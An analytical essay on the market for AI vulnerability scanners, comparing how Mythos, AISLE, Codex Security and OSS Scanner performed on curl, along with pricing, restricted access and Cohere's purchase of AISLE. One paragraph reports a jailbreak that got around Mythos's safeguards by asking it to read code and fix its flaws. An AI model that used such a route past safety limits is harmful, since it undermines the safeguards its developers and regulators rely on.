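The Mythos report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he allowed that it might do better on other code. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had more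 bugs to find, and easier ones.

AISLE and others soon found vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos had missed. The June release of curl fixed 18 CVEs, a record. Mythos found one of them and AISLE says it found six, which leaves 11 from other people and companies.

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a post of 24 August in which Stenberg says that Anthropic's Mythos couldn't find any more bugs in curl and that the list from Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, was empty. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and six of them received CVEs within days. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, replied that he was seeing the same thing there.

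Three weeks later, an Anthropic researcher found a much worse flaw in curl using OSS Scanner, the company's new service for open-source projects. Stenberg describes in *A UAF turned RCE* how the flaw lets a malicious server corrupt curl's memory during an upload and, in rare circumstances, run its own commands on the user's machine. The curl project rated it high severity, shortened its release cycle by two weeks, and called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Both AISLE and Mythos had apparently missed it in August.

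| Month in 2026 | Scanner | Claimed vulnerabilities | Accepted by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos | 5 | 1 low |
| August | Mythos and Codex Security | 0 | 0 |
| August | AISLE | 29 | 6 low, at first review |
| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 | 1 high |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 low |

The leading tool changed as tools improved and different ones were run on the code. AISLE found 35 published CVEs in curl in about a year, more than any other person or group has ever found there. But a single high-severity flaw may matter more to users than many low-severity ones, so the count doesn't show who helped them most.

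The September find also supports the case for harnesses, though not for AISLE's in particular. Anthropic's technology found nothing in August, then found the worst flaw of the year in September. Anthropic, itself a frontier lab, built OSS Scanner but, according to Stenberg, doesn't officially say which model it uses, so a newer model may explain part of the change.

### Reports that nobody wants

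OSS Scanner's November batch shows how extra findings can lose their value. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the curl team accepted five of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs, and found one completely wrong. Although 41 reports identified real problems, only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities, below the average for reports curl had received in 2026. The project had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the figure is hard to compare with AISLE's six out of 29.

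The maintainers spent days on the batch. Stenberg found the problems so trivial that the project may reconsider taking part. By then the project had started asking people to report all low- and medium-severity problems publicly, because the maintainers were close to their limit and hoped others would share the work.

For a maintainer in that position, the value of one more low-severity bug is close to zero, and can be negative after accounting for the time spent reading the report. This weakens the case for paying extra for a stronger model that finds more of these bugs, and also the case for AISLE's favourite measure. A supplier that finds fewer bugs but picks the right ones, explains them briefly and fixes them could be worth more than one with a longer list. Stenberg praises AISLE partly for its "team of skilled humans", who have also written several dozen of curl's code changes and would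 be harder for customers to replace than a prompt.

### What the labs sell, and to whom

Like the security companies, the labs build harnesses. OpenAI has Codex Security, which began as an agent called Aardvark, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. Both labs restrict access to their strongest security models and give selected open-source projects help that would otherwise be expensive.

| Offer | Who can use it | Price or terms |
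|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved customers | $20 per million input tokens, $100 per million output tokens |
| OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that enrol | Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines |
| Patch the Planet | Selected open-source projects | ChatGPT Pro, API credits and conditional access to Codex Security |

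These prices support both sides. Mythos's price has fallen since April, as one would expect if labs have to compete, although cheaper computing could also explain the fall. But OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Cyber as for its general model, GPT-6 Astra. It evidently thinks some buyers will pay extra for security skills, or for a model that refuses fewer security tasks.

Restricted access has been a nuisance even for people the labs wanted to help. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, signed a contract and waited for weeks, but in the end someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. OSS Scanner avoids the problem because the project never handles the model.

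Patch the Planet, which OpenAI announced in June, relies on the expertise of Trail of Bits, a security firm that assigned its whole research organisation to the first phase. Its engineers worked with GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects, identified hundreds of issues and had merged dozens of patches by the time of the announcement. They also built reusable tools, including one that searches a project for variants of past CVEs and has several agents judge each candidate.

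The engineers checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. OpenAI writes that this step was extremely valuable because frontier models still produce many false positives. So a lab with one of the best models still needed a harness and a team of experts, much as Fort argues. But OpenAI could get both by working with a partner, so labs can have access to a security company's expertise.

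### Five weeks to a rival

Anthropic's lead over other labs was brief on at least one important set of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. Riegler and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reported on 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that the Institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, comparable to Mythos.

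The title of Schneier's post is a little stronger than that evidence supports. Attacking a simulated network is a different skill from finding new flaws in source code, and other tests gave different results. On ExploitBench, for example, Mythos scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.5.

Still, a buyer who wanted Mythos-level help could soon get something close to it elsewhere. In the formula, the number of extra bugs Mythos could find shrank because the alternative got better. But the alternative was another lab's flagship model, so this supports only half of the business argument. It suggests that labs will have to compete with each other on price, not that small models will replace them or that their revenue will go to security companies.

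### Three weeks without the models

In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer for about three weeks. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own testers at CAISI judged the models' safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to accept conditions on detecting risks, helping to develop standards and reporting malicious activity.

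Anthropic said the cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Riegler and colleagues quote the company's defence that the vulnerabilities seemed relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This defence is close to Fort's argument, at least for simple flaws. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce the same result in an equivalent harness and a reasonable time. Like the buyer's formula, the scale measures only what a model adds beyond the alternatives.

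Fort treats the suspension as proof that defenders shouldn't depend on a single US company. He had told NATO officials the same thing three weeks before it happened. A company that owns its harness and runs open-weight models on its own machines could have kept scanning in June.

He is right about the risk, but the episode doesn't show how many bugs the replacement would have found. It does give buyers another risk to consider. A customer who loses a model for three weeks a year loses about 6% of its use, which is tolerable for a company that audits its code once a year but much less so for one that checks every change. A second supplier, which could be another frontier lab, would cover most of that risk. A government or bank that can't send its code abroad needs a model it can run itself, and will accept a weaker one if it must.

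### Who switches models

Large security teams seem to avoid depending on one model. NOVA, the discovery system at the security company Palo Alto Networks, combines the company's own harnesses with several leading frontier models, according to Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*. Microsoft had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing but still announced its own "multi-model agentic security system" in May. Cloudflare also switches between frontier models.

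A customer who can switch has strong bargaining power. But these companies are choosing among expensive models, so the labs as a group still get paid. None of this evidence shows how often the companies switch, how they divide their spending or whether they have negotiated lower prices, so we can't tell from it who keeps the margin.

A frontier lab can still earn revenue from a low-cost harness. The slogan of *Revelio* is that nobody needs a secret model, but its pipeline uses two Anthropic models, the low-cost Claude Haiku 4.5 to suggest flaws and the mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 to demonstrate them. The pipeline scanned nine open-source projects for about $300 and found 19 vulnerabilities in files that had already been fuzzed.

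At about $33 a project, a lab would have to sell about 36,000 cheap scans to match the $1.2 million that a customer would have paid for OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. Labs therefore have much more to gain from buyers who want deep searches than from buyers who want cheap ones, unless every company starts running cheap scans on every code change.

### A model maker buys AISLE

The clearest evidence from investors came in October, when Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, announced plans to acquire AISLE and start a cybersecurity business. It completed the purchase on 13 November. *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026), an article on the news site BetaKit, reports that AISLE's 50 employees are joining a workforce of more than 800 and that the companies didn't disclose the price.

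Cohere bought AISLE, though it could presumably have paid for access to a stronger model or built a scanner around its own. The purchase suggests that AISLE's system and the people behind it had value that a model maker couldn't quickly reproduce, though nobody can estimate that value without knowing the price.

The deal also makes it harder to separate the system's contribution from the model's. Cohere says that Fort will lead its AI security research and join its core work on developing and training models. If AISLE's experience goes into training Cohere's models, the next version of AISLE's scanner may succeed because of both the system and the model. AISLE's claims also now serve a different commercial interest. Cohere sells what it calls sovereign AI, which customers can run in private or isolated systems, so it benefits if buyers believe that control over the system matters more than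 having the best model.

So far, harness builders have kept some of the value, but not in the way the argument predicts. A model maker bought one of the best-known builders, and OpenAI recruited another to work beside its own staff. The labs need these companies' expertise and have the money to acquire it.

### Security and the rest of the business

Frontier labs also sell their models for programming, research and office work, and Fort's claim about zero-days doesn't extend to these uses. If cheap models took over vulnerability scanning completely, a lab would lose that market but could still sell the same model for everything else.

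Having other customers also helps a lab compete in security, because it can spread the cost of training a model across all of them. The price of a security scan then has to cover little more than the cost of running it. A company that trains a model only for security has to recover the full training cost from its security customers, though this may not matter much because fine-tuning a small open-weight model is cheap.

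The wider business is in danger when a model is too good at security, rather than not good enough. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and so gave up sales to people who wanted it for other work. In June, Fable 5 customers who had nothing to do with security also lost access because of the dispute over a request to fix some code.
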